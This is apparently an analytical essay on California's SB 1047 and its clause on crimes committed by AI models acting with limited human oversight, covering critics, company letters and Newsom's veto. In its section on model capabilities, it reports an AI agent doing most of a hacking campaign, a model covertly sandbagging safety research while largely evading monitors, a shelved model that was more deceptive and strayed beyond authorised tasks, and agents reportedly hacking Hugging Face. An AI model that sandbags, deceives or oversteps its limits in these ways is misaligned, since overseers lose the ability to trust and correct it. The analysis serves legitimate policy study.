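| Assembly privacy committee's staff | Favourable | Yes, by quoting AI company employees |
| Wiener | For | Barely, mostly as "automated crime" |
| Chamber of Progress | Against | Yes, and dismissed it as fiction |
| Lemley | Doubtful | Yes, as "rogue AI" |
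| LeCun | Against | Only as part of existential risk |
| Lofgren | Against | No, existential risk and weapons |
| NetChoice's coalition | Against | No, weapons |
| Ng | Against | No, misuse by people |
| Li | Against | No, bias and deepfakes |

### What models could do by late 2026

Some of the evidence the critics had asked for arrived within a year. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of frontier AI experts that Li helped lead. In its final report of June 2025, the group wrote that evidence for "loss of control concerns" had grown even since its March draft. Senator Scott Wiener's office quoted the report when promoting his next bill. Experimental results were still mixed, as the conflicting studies of self-copying show.

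#### Break-ins with little human help

The clearest evidence of what AI models could do came from a real attack. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), Anthropic reported that hackers had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-backed group.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and that the hackers stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. The hackers succeeded in only a small number of cases. Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret.

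The hackers' orders would not have excluded the campaign from the clause, but it is less certain whether the campaign met the oversight condition. The hackers chose the targets and approved the main steps, which gave them effective control, so their oversight was not "limited" on the narrow reading of the word. On the wide reading it was, because they left most steps to the model.

The middle reading fits this case badly because it depends on whether people could have noticed and stopped the harm, and here the people in charge wanted it to happen.

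Anthropic gave no dollar figure for the damage, and breaking into one company would not usually cause $500 million in losses. In 2024, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that supported the bill, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the $500 million threshold would be "extremely challenging to practically assess in preliminary testing" and asked Wiener to remove it for both cyberattacks and autonomous criminal conduct.

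Even so, the campaign weakens the claim that fears about AI agents had "no basis in reality". It also supports Scharre's argument about speed, because Anthropic detected the campaign within a year of the veto. It does not show that a model would attack anyone without being told to.

#### Models that depart from instructions

In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks. It completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as research to make models more capable. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference.

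OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed this behaviour. This matters for the clause's oversight condition because a company may believe it is supervising a model when its monitoring cannot detect the relevant behaviour. Such oversight could well count as "limited" on the middle reading, under which the test is whether people could realistically notice and stop the harm.

The finding is much weaker evidence of criminal inclination. Doing a job badly is not a crime, and nobody was hurt. OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about tasks such as teaching other models to evade monitors, and thought an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of those cases. Quietly holding back on work it objects to shows that a model can conceal things from its developer, but not that it has any interest in stealing.

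Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October launch of a second model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it performed badly in tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. Supporters of SB 1047 could cite this as proof that testing before release finds real problems. Opponents could answer that OpenAI found the problem and held the model back without SB 1047 in force. Neither OpenAI nor the newspaper quantified the harm the model might have done.

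### Looking for a real case

As of early December 2026, no publicly reported incident clearly meets every condition of the clause. The closest candidate became public that autumn. In September, Senator Scott Wiener and the lead sponsors of AI safety laws in New York and Illinois issued a joint warning. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) cited reports of AI agents "hacking companies in the real world" and trying to trick people into installing malicious software, and called this "a warning shot to us all". Wiener's office identified one case, in which OpenAI agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others to download.

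Breaking into a company's computers can be a Penal Code crime, and the lawmakers described the behaviour as models "going rogue", which suggests nobody was controlling them closely. But the lawmakers gave no figure for the damage, and without evidence of a loss near $500 million, the incident does not meet the clause's first condition. It is still closer to the supporters' fears than the 2025 espionage campaign, because the lawmakers presented it as a failure to control AI agents, whereas people had ordered the espionage.

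Software has caused losses of that size without supervision. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a program that spread by itself between computers and wiped their data. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion. NotPetya was not an AI model and followed fixed instructions, so the clause would not have covered it. It is still a useful precedent because it shows that an attack can become extremely expensive after the attackers have stopped directing it.

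#### The Bybit theft

Thefts that people directed throughout have also exceeded the clause's $500 million threshold. In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, a theft the FBI blamed on North Korea.

The hackers had tampered with the wallet software that Bybit used, so its staff approved a transfer that looked routine. People ran the operation, and investigators did not attribute it to an AI model.

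| Condition | Hugging Face break-in | Bybit theft |
|---|---|---|
| Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | No figure published | Yes, about $1.5 billion |
| Covered model caused or materially enabled it | Probably | No known link |
| The model acted with limited human oversight | Apparently | No, people ran the operation |
| Its conduct would be a crime if a human did it | Probably | Does not apply, since the thieves were human |

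Such a theft would fall within the clause only if an AI model carried it out with limited human oversight. Suppose hackers hijacked an exchange's AI tool and used it to move the money. If they directed the tool closely, they would be overseeing it, even though the exchange's staff had lost control. The tool would be acting with limited oversight if the hackers gave it a general instruction and left it to work out how to reach the money.

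The comparison with a human offender would cause a second problem, because a hijacked tool may treat the hackers' commands as ordinary requests from its owner. A bank clerk who sends money to a thief on a forged instruction from her manager has not committed theft, because she did not intend to steal. If the tool behaved like that clerk, its conduct would not count as a crime under the clause, though the hackers' conduct would.

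The bill's cyberattack item might fit this invented case better, but only if a court treated a cryptocurrency exchange as critical infrastructure.

The Bybit theft shows that losses from one online theft can far exceed the clause's $500 million threshold, so the threshold was realistic. The hackers planned the theft and carried out the deception themselves. If they had instead told an agent built on a covered model to rob the exchange and left it to do all of this alone, the same loss would probably have met every condition of the clause.

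## The dispute over the wording and over who should answer for the harm

Someone could expect AI models to commit large crimes one day and still think SB 1047 was the wrong way to prevent them. Critics said the bill was vague, held developers responsible for what other people did, threatened models anyone can download, and duplicated existing law. They nearly always made these objections to the bill as a whole, and some apply much better to the limited-oversight clause than others.

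### Vague wording

Much of the clause could be read in more than one way, but few critics mentioned it. Context Fund called the whole definition of critical harm ambiguous. Most other critics objected to different parts of the bill.

In April 2024 the California Chamber of Commerce criticised the bill's definition of an AI safety incident, which at the time included a model "autonomously engaging in a sustained sequence of unsafe behavior". The Chamber objected that the bill did not define "unsafe", so developers would have to guess which events to report. It did not question "autonomously", which the bill also left undefined and which then appeared in the limited-oversight clause as well.

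Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener on 2 August that the bill was "rife with ambiguities". It cited the phrase "reasonable assurance" and the definition of artificial intelligence, which relied on undefined words such as "outputs" and "environments". The startup accelerator Y Combinator had already claimed that courts might apply the bill to Google's search algorithm.

Anthropic came closest to addressing the clause in its July letter. It asked the Legislature to remove the item on other grave harms of comparable severity from the definition of critical harm, calling it a "vague catch-all."

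| Wording | Who called it vague | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| "Unsafe behavior" in the definition of a safety incident | CalChamber | Removed |
| Definition of artificial intelligence | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | Kept |
| "Reasonable assurance" | Andreessen Horowitz | Replaced with "reasonable care" |
| Harms of "comparable severity" | Anthropic | Kept |
| "Autonomously" in the limited-oversight clause | No prominent critic | Replaced |
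| "Limited" oversight and "mass casualties" | No prominent critic | Kept |

The Senate Judiciary Committee partly agreed with the critics. In April it described the developers' obligations as "arguably overly vague" and noted that many of the bill's standards depended on what was reasonable. It wanted concrete benchmarks to guide developers and help prosecutors hold them accountable. Wiener promised to keep working on the language.

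Wiener (2024) defended the wording in a letter of 1 July to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, and invited them to suggest alternatives for anything they found unclear. He said that both houses had agreed on the definition of artificial intelligence after consulting European Union officials. He argued that no court would apply the bill to ordinary software, because it covered only models above the computing and cost thresholds.

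That is a good answer about which companies had duties, but it is less complete for the limited-oversight clause, because the model that did the harm did not have to be a covered model. If a covered model wrote a simple program that went on to steal money, a court might have had to decide whether the program was an "artificial intelligence model", and the breadth of that definition would then have mattered.

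Andreessen Horowitz also warned that vague laws can be unconstitutional, especially if they carry criminal penalties. This argument was weak against the final text because the August amendments had removed the requirement for company officers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. Courts also usually tolerate more vagueness in civil rules for businesses than in criminal law, and negligence law has long relied on the word "reasonable".

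The practical objection is stronger, but its strength depends on the duty. A developer deciding how to test an AI sales agent would not have needed to know exactly when oversight becomes "limited" or how many deaths count as "mass casualties". The precautions against a $400 million fraud are much the same as those against a $600 million one. Precise limits matter more for a prohibition such as the bill's bar on release, which could have required a company to withhold a model because of a risk whose definition its lawyers could not agree on.

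Anthropic's objection to the catch-all is also sound, because the catch-all weakened the limited-oversight clause's conditions on crime and oversight. A catch-all is useful because no drafter can list every possible disaster, but the Legislature could have reduced the problem by requiring deaths or serious injuries under this one.

### Users, businesses and developers

CalChamber argued that "liability should rest with the user who intended to do harm", because a developer could not foresee or block every harmful use of its model. Y Combinator made a similar objection about misuse. Its letter, quoted in Geek News Central's *Little Tech Brings a Big Flex to Sacramento* (2024), called the burdens imposed by the bill's liability rules "unusual". R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* went further and said developers would have to guarantee that nobody could misuse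 their models.

The bill did not require a guarantee. The coalition was criticising the "limited duty exemption", which the June amendments abolished. The final text made developers liable only for breaching a duty.

CalChamber's principle works well when a criminal tells a model to steal and leaves it running, because the criminal is to blame and existing law already applies. But the principle provides no answer when no user intended harm. Suppose a shop owner tells an AI agent to increase boiler sales, and the agent starts inventing ten-year guarantees. The owner did not intend fraud, and the model cannot pay damages. If only people who intend harm are liable, the customers bear the whole loss. The clause was best suited to cases like this one.

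CalChamber could have replied that the shop should pay because it left the agent unsupervised. That would be a reasonable principle, but a different one, based on carelessness instead of intent. Suppose the developer supplied the agent with a setting that sent every new promise to an employee for approval, and the shop turned it off to save $90,000 a year in wages. The shop would then have created the limited oversight needed for the clause to apply, possibly without the developer's knowledge.

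SB 1047 left the responsibility of deployers, the businesses that use a model, to existing law. Mozilla (2024), in a letter with the AI organisations Hugging Face and EleutherAI, wanted responsibility to reflect the ability of developers and deployers to "cause or mitigate harms".

By that test, both companies should answer for the boiler fraud. The shop could have kept the approval setting on. The developer could have trained the agent not to lie and tested it with the setting off, because some customers were bound to turn it off. The bill covered only the developer's half of the problem, but that did not make it wrong to regulate developers.

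In its July letter, Anthropic compared AI developers with laptop manufacturers. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, courts do not blame the manufacturer, which has no realistic way to prevent it. Anthropic argued that AI is different because developers can in principle train a model to avoid destructive behaviour and to resist people who want to use it destructively. It concluded that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic uses and should share liability if a weakness in their safety plan materially contributed to a disaster, even if someone else helped to bring it about.

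This reasoning applies even better to harm by an unsupervised model than to misuse, because the destructive behaviour is the model's own. The words "in principle" are a difficulty, though, because if nobody knows how to keep a model honest through months of unsupervised work, its developer has less power to prevent the harm than the laptop comparison suggests. The developer can still refuse to sell the model for that kind of work, or tell customers that it is unsuitable.

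CalChamber's objection is strongest where a developer tested how its model behaved without supervision, warned customers about what it found and supplied a sensible approval setting that a customer then switched off. A court could have decided that this developer had taken reasonable care, but the decision would have depended on the facts, as in other negligence cases. Companies therefore could not have been certain of the outcome before a launch.

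### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can run a copy. These "open-weight" models, often loosely called open source, pose a problem for a rule about human oversight because the developer cannot recall downloaded copies or see how closely people supervise them.

According to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, critics feared that the bill's liability rules would discourage companies such as Meta from publishing their models, which would hurt startups that cannot afford to train their own. Wiener told a sceptical audience at Y Combinator's headquarters that he supported open source and was not trying to shut it down. Andreessen Horowitz argued that open models increase competition and are easier for governments and the public to examine.

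#### Control over copies

In his August reply to Representative Lofgren, Wiener wrote that developers' duty to be able to shut down a model ended once it was no longer in their possession, for example after it had been open-sourced. Andreessen Horowitz had correctly pointed out nine days earlier that the bill's text at the time set no such limit for the covered model itself.

The final text closed this gap. It had probably mattered little in practice, because even an unmodified copy counted as a derivative, so the shutdown duty already did not cover a copy that someone else had downloaded.

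CalChamber had also objected that reporting safety incidents would require developers to monitor every use of an open model. The final text addressed this too, by limiting the reporting requirement to models and derivatives that the developer controlled.

The limits on control did not apply to the decision to publish, so before release a developer would still have had to consider the risk from copies it would never see. For this clause, it would have had to assume that some people would run the model unsupervised. The bill did not ban open-weight models, but it would have made publishing a highly capable one riskier for the developer.

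#### Changes made by other people

Wiener also promised that open-source developers would not be liable for models that others had substantially fine-tuned, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. Under the final text, a company that fine-tuned a covered model above the bill's limits became the developer of a new covered model. The cost limit was $10 million, similar to the proposal in Anthropic's July letter of $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater.

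In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noticed that the threshold was far too high to help with most altered copies. Leaked figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. But OpenAI had said that fine-tuning could begin to change a model's behaviour with 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens.

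The fine-tuning threshold was 30% of the computing power needed to train the smallest covered model. For a model trained on 13 trillion tokens, 30% would be about 3.9 trillion, nearly 20 million times the amount in the committee's example. Somebody could change a model's behaviour with far less computing power than the threshold, while the original developer remained responsible for guarding against the result. The committee wrote that it was "not clear" that the developer could do this. Its solution was to let a state regulator adjust the computing threshold from 2027.

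The final definition of a derivative had an odd cost condition that, read literally, excluded cheaply fine-tuned copies. Even under that reading, the original developer would not have been fully protected, because the original covered model could have materially enabled a crime committed by the altered copy.

#### The developer's contribution

The August amendments gave developers a third protection by excluding harms that their own activities had not caused or materially enabled. Suppose a gang downloads a model, removes its safeguards and sets it to run frauds alone. The gang chose to commit fraud, but the model's ability to hold conversations and manage accounts came from the developer. A court would probably have found that publishing the model materially enabled the fraud.

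The developer would have had a strong defence if the gang could have used an equally capable free model instead. This would have favoured companies that published later, because each could point to models already available. The first company to publish a model capable of running such a fraud would have had the weakest defence.

The replies on control answered the objection to shutdown, but the other two replies did not remove the risk of publishing an open-weight model. Whether that was a fault in the bill depends on how dangerous such models are. If a model could commit fraud on a huge scale without supervision, its developer would have good reason to be careful before publishing it, because nobody could recall it afterwards. If the model could not commit such fraud, the developer should have been able to show this by testing, although poor tests for unsupervised crime would have made that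 harder.

### Whether existing law was enough

Andreessen Horowitz called the bill unnecessary because existing laws already banned many of the harms. It cited federal criminal laws on weapons of mass destruction, biological weapons and large cyberattacks. But those laws punish people, and the people around an unsupervised model may have committed no crime. The owner of the boiler shop, for example, did not intend to defraud anyone. Of the bill's three specific kinds of critical harm, existing criminal law covered harm by a model acting with limited human oversight least well.

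Civil law is a more serious alternative, because a victim can sue a careless company without proving that it intended harm. Wiener himself told the two investment firms in July that people could already sue the developer of any model, large or small, that contributed to an injury. In an interview published by Lawfare (2024), he called developers' existing liability "profoundly broader" than that under his bill.

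He was trying to reassure startups, but his argument also made the bill sound less necessary. Andreessen Horowitz called the bill unnecessary, then argued that it created substantial new liability. Citing a 2022 California Supreme Court decision, the firm noted that software contracts often prevent customers from suing in negligence for purely financial losses. It also listed the bill's new duties, its large penalties and the power to seek court orders.

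Wiener and Andreessen Horowitz were partly describing different things. Wiener argued that many people could sue under existing law, while only the Attorney General could sue for a breach of SB 1047's safety duties. Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill created new obligations for developers. Both were correct, but Wiener overstated the limit on lawsuits when he wrote that the Attorney General could sue only if a catastrophe occurred. The bill at the time and the final version also allowed action over some smaller harms and imminent threats.

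Andreessen Horowitz's own account of financial losses weakens its claim that the bill was redundant, because the limited-oversight clause covered large frauds for which a careless developer might otherwise owe customers nothing.

The bill's larger addition to existing law would have been to require tests and safeguards before release, whereas a negligence lawsuit usually begins after someone has suffered a loss. In the boiler case, the developer would have had to consider, before any customer bought a boiler, what its agent might do under pressure to sell. The earlier duty matters most for mass casualties, because compensation cannot undo them.

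Anthropic wanted less of this early regulation. In July it argued that the state might be wrong about which precautions worked, because AI safety was still basic research. It proposed letting companies design their own safety plans, requiring them to be honest about those plans, and making them liable if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. Sceptics could ignore risks they did not believe in, but at "their own peril".

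There was a good case for this approach to crimes by AI models acting with limited human oversight, because nobody had settled on the right tests for them. But customers and bystanders would have suffered before the company did, and a company cannot pay more in damages than it and its insurers can afford. Fear of a future lawsuit also does little to restrain a company that considers the disaster impossible. The final bill was a compromise that let companies design their own tests and plans but required them to do this work even if they thought the danger was imaginary.

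### What the AI companies wrote

In their detailed letters about SB 1047, the large AI companies mostly discussed regulators, liability and the effects on innovation. Of the letters from Anthropic and OpenAI, only Anthropic's July letter mentioned the danger behind the limited-oversight clause, and it did not comment on the clause's wording.

In a letter on 23 July, three weeks after the clause had reached its final form, Anthropic took a "support if amended" position and proposed two changes to the definition of critical harm. It wanted to remove the catch-all and to exclude military and intelligence operations that served US national security. The Legislature adopted neither change. Anthropic named AI acting autonomously as a catastrophic risk and examined the definition closely enough to propose these changes, so its silence on the clause suggests that it had no serious objection, though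 this is weaker evidence than an endorsement would have been.

By 21 August, Anthropic thought the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, although it was "not certain of this". It described the new text as roughly halfway between the original bill and its own proposals. It favoured the bill mainly because companies would have to publish safety plans, be honest about them and invest in research on reducing risk. This time it wrote about misuse, which it thought could become serious in cybersecurity and biology within one to three years, and did not mention models acting on their own.

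OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on the same day to oppose the bill. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that the federal government should regulate advanced models because they affected national security and competition with China, though he accepted that states could pass targeted laws on subjects such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. The only critical harms he named were from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

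Kwon's argument is persuasive for nuclear weapons, since the expertise and much of the relevant intelligence are federal, but less so for the limited-oversight clause. States routinely deal with theft, fraud and homicide, and the clause used the California Penal Code to define which conduct counted. A national rule would still have spared companies different requirements in different states.

Meta's objections were mainly about feasibility. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reported on a five-page letter in which Meta vice president Rob Sherman complained of a duty to meet "standards that don't exist" and of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers".

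In *Setting the Record Straight*, the bill's supporters answered a similar complaint from House Democrats. They pointed out that the bill did not require developers to follow testing guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and that NIST had in any case published guidance in July. Wiener had cited a NIST draft from that month, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, in his reply to Lofgren. As its title indicates, the draft is about misuse, which limits its relevance to this clause because nobody is misusing a model that commits crimes unprompted. Meta's complaint about missing standards was therefore stronger for unsupervised conduct than for weapons or hacking.

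Google also wrote to Wiener with concerns, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI* (2024) described the letters from Google, Meta and Microsoft as lengthy. The published accounts do not make clear whether Google or Meta discussed the limited-oversight clause.

| Company | Position in 2024 | Main concerns | Models acting with little oversight |
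|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July | Support if amended | Enforcement before harm, a new regulator | Named the danger but did not discuss the clause |
| Anthropic, August | Benefits likely outweighed costs | Court orders, audits, reporting deadlines | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI | Opposed | State instead of federal regulation | Not mentioned |
| Meta | Critical | Missing standards, open models | Unclear |
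| Google | Raised concerns | Not clear from press reports | Unclear |

When Anthropic endorsed Wiener's next AI safety bill in 2025, it still criticised SB 1047, saying that "prescriptive technical mandates" had plagued the earlier bill. That complaint was about how the state would make companies prevent disasters, not about the kinds of disaster the bill listed.

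## Whether Newsom's veto message engaged with the clause

Governor Newsom did not discuss the limited-oversight clause in his message of 29 September 2024 vetoing SB 1047 (Newsom, 2024). He never mentioned AI acting autonomously, human oversight, shutting down a model, or the definition of critical harm. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, ignored how people would use them, and lacked a sound basis in evidence. Only the objection about evidence could have been aimed at preparing for the kind of harm the clause covers, and he did not apply it there.

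### The closest wording

Newsom's message is about 750 words long, and two phrases in it come closest to addressing the clause. One is "catastrophic harm", which he used when he summarised the bill's purpose and again when he wrote that ways of dealing with such harm were changing quickly. The phrase could cover all four kinds of critical harm in the bill, so it does not show that he had the clause in mind.

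The other is his warning that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security about controlling this fast-moving technology". He almost certainly meant control through regulation, because he begins the sentence by complaining that the bill covered only the most expensive models. Out of context, the phrase could be mistaken for a warning about AI escaping human control.

Newsom also wanted "severe consequences for bad actors". That phrase usually refers to people who misuse a technology, but if an AI agent starts defrauding customers unprompted, there may be no one who misused it. He could have meant careless developers as well, though he did not say so.

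Newsom could easily have criticised the shutdown requirement, which was closely tied to models acting unsupervised. CalChamber's *Artificial Intelligence* lists full shutdowns among the "unworkable requirements" that it said the Legislature never fixed. The requirement was also well known. Michigan Public's (2024) report on the veto described it as a "kill switch" for systems that people misused or that "went rogue".

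### Small models

Newsom's main complaint was that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so. This bears on who would have to guard against the harm described in the limited-oversight clause. Suppose a company spends $4 million training a model to run online auctions, without using a covered model. Nobody supervises it, and it cheats bidders out of $700 million. Its conduct would fit the clause's description, but the bill would not have applied to the model or the company.

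Newsom was right about that gap, but the Legislature could have closed it by changing which models the bill covered. It would not have needed to rewrite the description of harmful conduct, which did not depend on a model's size.

Newsom suggested evaluating a system's "actual risks" instead of its cost and the computing power used to train it. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) accept that cost and computing power can be poor guides to danger, but argue that they may be the only workable measures until government agencies can evaluate AI systems well. Their argument is especially strong for crimes that AI models commit with limited human oversight, because the tests his alternative needed were still poor.

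Newsom wrote that dangerous small models "may emerge", and CBS News reported at the time of the veto that no existing model had reached the bill's $100 million threshold. He was therefore comparing two groups of models that might become dangerous later. The comparison is reasonable, but it does not fit well with his demand elsewhere in the message for evidence of risk.

### High-risk settings

Newsom also complained that SB 1047 did not consider whether people used an AI system in high-risk environments, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. Instead, he wrote, it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

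This fairly describes the developer's duties, since a developer would have had to test a covered model regardless of whether customers planned to use it to run a chemical plant or write recipes. It describes the harms less accurately, because whether a model acts with limited human oversight depends on how someone has deployed it. The same model could meet the clause's oversight condition in one business and not in another.

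Still, the clause depended on the model's conduct and the resulting harm, while Newsom wanted rules based on where people use AI and what they use it for. The table compares the two approaches using invented cases.

| Invented case | High-risk setting, critical decision or sensitive data? | Within the clause? |
|---|---|---|
| An unsupervised sales agent built on a covered model lies to homeowners and takes $620 million | Probably not | Probably |
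| A covered model suggests drug doses, a doctor checks each one, and an ordinary error kills 200 patients | Yes | No |
| A small model with no link to a covered model runs a chemical plant unsupervised and disables the alarms to save money, and 200 people die | Yes | No |
| An unsupervised agent built on a covered model turns off hospital ventilators to cut costs, and 200 patients die | Yes | Yes, if a human who did this would be guilty of a crime |

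The sales agent is the hardest case for Newsom's approach. Selling home repairs is an ordinary function, and the agent is dangerous because it lies to thousands of people while nobody checks what it promises. A law limited to hospitals, power grids and similar places would not cover the agent.

Newsom's approach has an advantage where lives are at stake. A regulator can identify every hospital in the state in advance and require a person to approve certain decisions there. Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to anticipate what its model might do for customers it had never met. The state could have used both approaches, requiring human approval in hospitals and fraud testing by developers.

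### An "empirical trajectory analysis"

Newsom's third objection was that SB 1047 was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". "Empirical trajectory analysis" is not a standard term, but *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), published the same day, applies it to frontier models, their capabilities and their risks. Newsom seems to have wanted researchers to measure how AI was changing and use the results to forecast its dangers.

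Casper and colleagues read the veto as an objection to regulating risks that nobody had yet observed. Some of Newsom's wording supports this reading. He praised federal guidance against "demonstrable risks" and said he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks". An AI model committing a crime with limited human oversight and causing $500 million in damage was not a known risk in 2024.

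But their quotation from Newsom's veto message is misleading. They add "[we need]" before a phrase about risk management "rooted in science and fact", which makes it a demand. In the original, he was describing work that experts were already doing. They also omit his statement that the state could not wait for a catastrophe.

A trajectory analysis would have to consider the future. If agents could work alone for an hour one year and for a day the next, that would be evidence for preparing for unsupervised crime before a serious case occurred. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), by the expert group that Newsom appointed, similarly included predictions and simulations as evidence, along with observed harms.

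Newsom's objection is therefore best read as a complaint that the Legislature had acted without a good forecast. Though he did not make the comparison, this objection would have applied more strongly to the limited-oversight clause than to the weapons item, because there was less evidence about what AI models would do unsupervised.

Even a lack of evidence would not have justified rejecting all of the bill's duties. Casper and colleagues distinguish rules that limit what developers may do with AI from rules about how they work, such as requirements to assess risks and report incidents. They accept that poor evidence can be a reason to delay limits, but argue that it is a reason to adopt rules of the second kind sooner, because they produce evidence. SB 1047 contained both kinds, so Newsom's objection, like Lofgren's, was stronger against the bar on release than against the duties to test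 and report.

### What Newsom conceded

Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". He supported safety protocols and "proactive guardrails", disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, and accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did not.

These concessions were substantial, and they set Newsom apart from opponents such as the Chamber of Progress, which had dismissed the danger as fiction. By his own reasoning, it would be wrong to ignore the possibility just because no unsupervised model had yet committed a crime on this scale.

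But Newsom did not specify which catastrophes he meant. Someone could want safety protocols against biological weapons and still think it far-fetched that an AI agent would commit a series of crimes. The concessions make it hard to argue that he rejected the clause as science fiction, but they are far from an endorsement of it.

### What he said and did elsewhere

Newsom had discussed the bill on 17 September at Dreamforce, a technology conference in San Francisco. According to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024), he was weighing which risks of AI were demonstrable and which were hypothetical. He worried that the bill would discourage AI development, and called some of the other AI bills awaiting his decision "more surgical". According to Zvi Mowshowitz, the odds on the betting site Polymarket that SB 1047 would become law fell from 46% to 20%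 that day.

House Democrats from California had drawn the same contrast a month earlier. In their August letter, quoted by Roll Call, they cited misinformation and nonconsensual deepfakes as "demonstrable AI risks". Harm by an unsupervised model would fit more easily among the hypothetical risks, but the press reports do not show Newsom classifying it that way.

The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) also quotes Newsom at the same conference on his "deep sense of responsibility" to address some of the "more extreme concerns" about AI. He noted that even AI's strongest promoters shared these concerns, but again he did not name them.

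Newsom's decisions on other bills that month give a little more evidence of his views on human oversight. The Office of the Governor of California listed SB 1120 among the bills he had signed. The bill set rules for health insurers that use AI to decide whether care is medically necessary, and barred them from letting the software replace a health care provider's judgement. But on the weekend he rejected SB 1047, he also announced his veto of a bill that would have required a human operator in autonomous vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds. The Los Angeles Times reported that he had offered amendments to the vehicle bill that were not accepted, and that he thought California could protect workers and still lead in technology.

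Newsom was therefore willing to require human judgement in one setting but not a human operator in another. Neither bill dealt with AI committing crimes, so his decisions on them are only indirect evidence of his view of the clause.

On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 896, which required the state's emergency services office to study generative AI's threats to critical infrastructure. His office said these included threats that could cause "mass casualty events". That wording resembles the limited-oversight clause's threshold, but the law was closer to SB 1047's cyberattack item because it dealt with infrastructure. SB 1047 would also have required developers to prevent the danger rather than the state to study it.

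On 29 September 2025, a year after the veto, the Office of the Governor of California (2025) announced that Newsom had signed SB 53, which has its own provision on AI acting without meaningful human oversight. This is the best evidence that he had no lasting objection to this kind of provision.

### How much his silence shows

Newsom's silence on the clause is defensible. Under California's constitution, a governor vetoes a bill by returning it with any objections to the house where it began, and he does not have to comment on every definition. If Newsom thought the bill regulated the wrong models in the wrong way, he had enough reason to reject it without examining each harm.

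Besides the limited-oversight clause, Newsom also did not mention chemical weapons, cyberattacks, audits or whistleblower protections. He referred to national security and critical infrastructure, which are closer to the weapons and cyberattack items, but only in general terms.

The defence is weaker for the alternative Newsom proposed. He wanted the state to consider actual risks and high-risk uses, so readers could reasonably expect him to explain how that approach would deal with a general-purpose agent that causes a disaster while doing ordinary work. A sentence or two would have been enough, and he had space to mention California's share of the world's leading AI companies and the other AI bills he had signed.

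Every objection in the veto message would still have applied if the Legislature had deleted the clause. The bill would have used the same cost threshold, made no distinction for high-risk settings and lacked a trajectory analysis. The message therefore gives no reason to think that the clause contributed to the veto.

### How supporters and critics replied

In a statement his office published on the day of the veto, Senator Scott Wiener complained that Newsom thought the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". These criticisms are compatible, because a bill can cover too few models and too many of their uses. Wiener also called any suggestion that the bill lacked empirical evidence "patently absurd", but he did not say what evidence there was about models acting unsupervised.

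In an interview for KQED's *California Blinks*, Wiener said the bill dealt with harms that "people are trying to perpetrate today", such as shutting down the electric grid or building a chemical weapon. "It's not science fiction at all," he added. That is a good answer for deliberate misuse, but it doesn't address harm by models acting with limited human oversight, which sceptics were most likely to call science fiction.

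Wiener also told KQED that the governor's office had not engaged with his office during the bill's passage. If so, Newsom had not raised the clause with him privately then either.

The bill's sponsors did not mention the clause in their statements. Calvin warned that catastrophic threats "may materialize quickly", and Olle blamed the influence of wealthy technology companies. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice worried that AI might "be used" to disrupt the financial system, shut down the power grid or create biological weapons. Disrupting the financial system could fit the clause if nobody was directing the AI, but "be used" suggests a person directing it.

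People who welcomed the veto had other priorities. According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), OpenAI looked forward to working with the state on deepfakes, child safety and AI literacy. Pelosi thanked Newsom for helping small entrepreneurs and academia, rather than "big tech", to dominate. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage pointed out, in a post quoted by thezvi, that this was an odd reason to praise a message that criticised the bill for leaving out smaller models.

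The journalist Kelsey Piper doubted that anyone in California believed Newsom's stated reason, and blamed lobbyists for the veto. thezvi was also sceptical, and argued that Newsom would have been even less likely to sign a more comprehensive bill. Neither had direct evidence of his motives, but if they were right, the message doesn't reliably show what he thought about any part of the bill.

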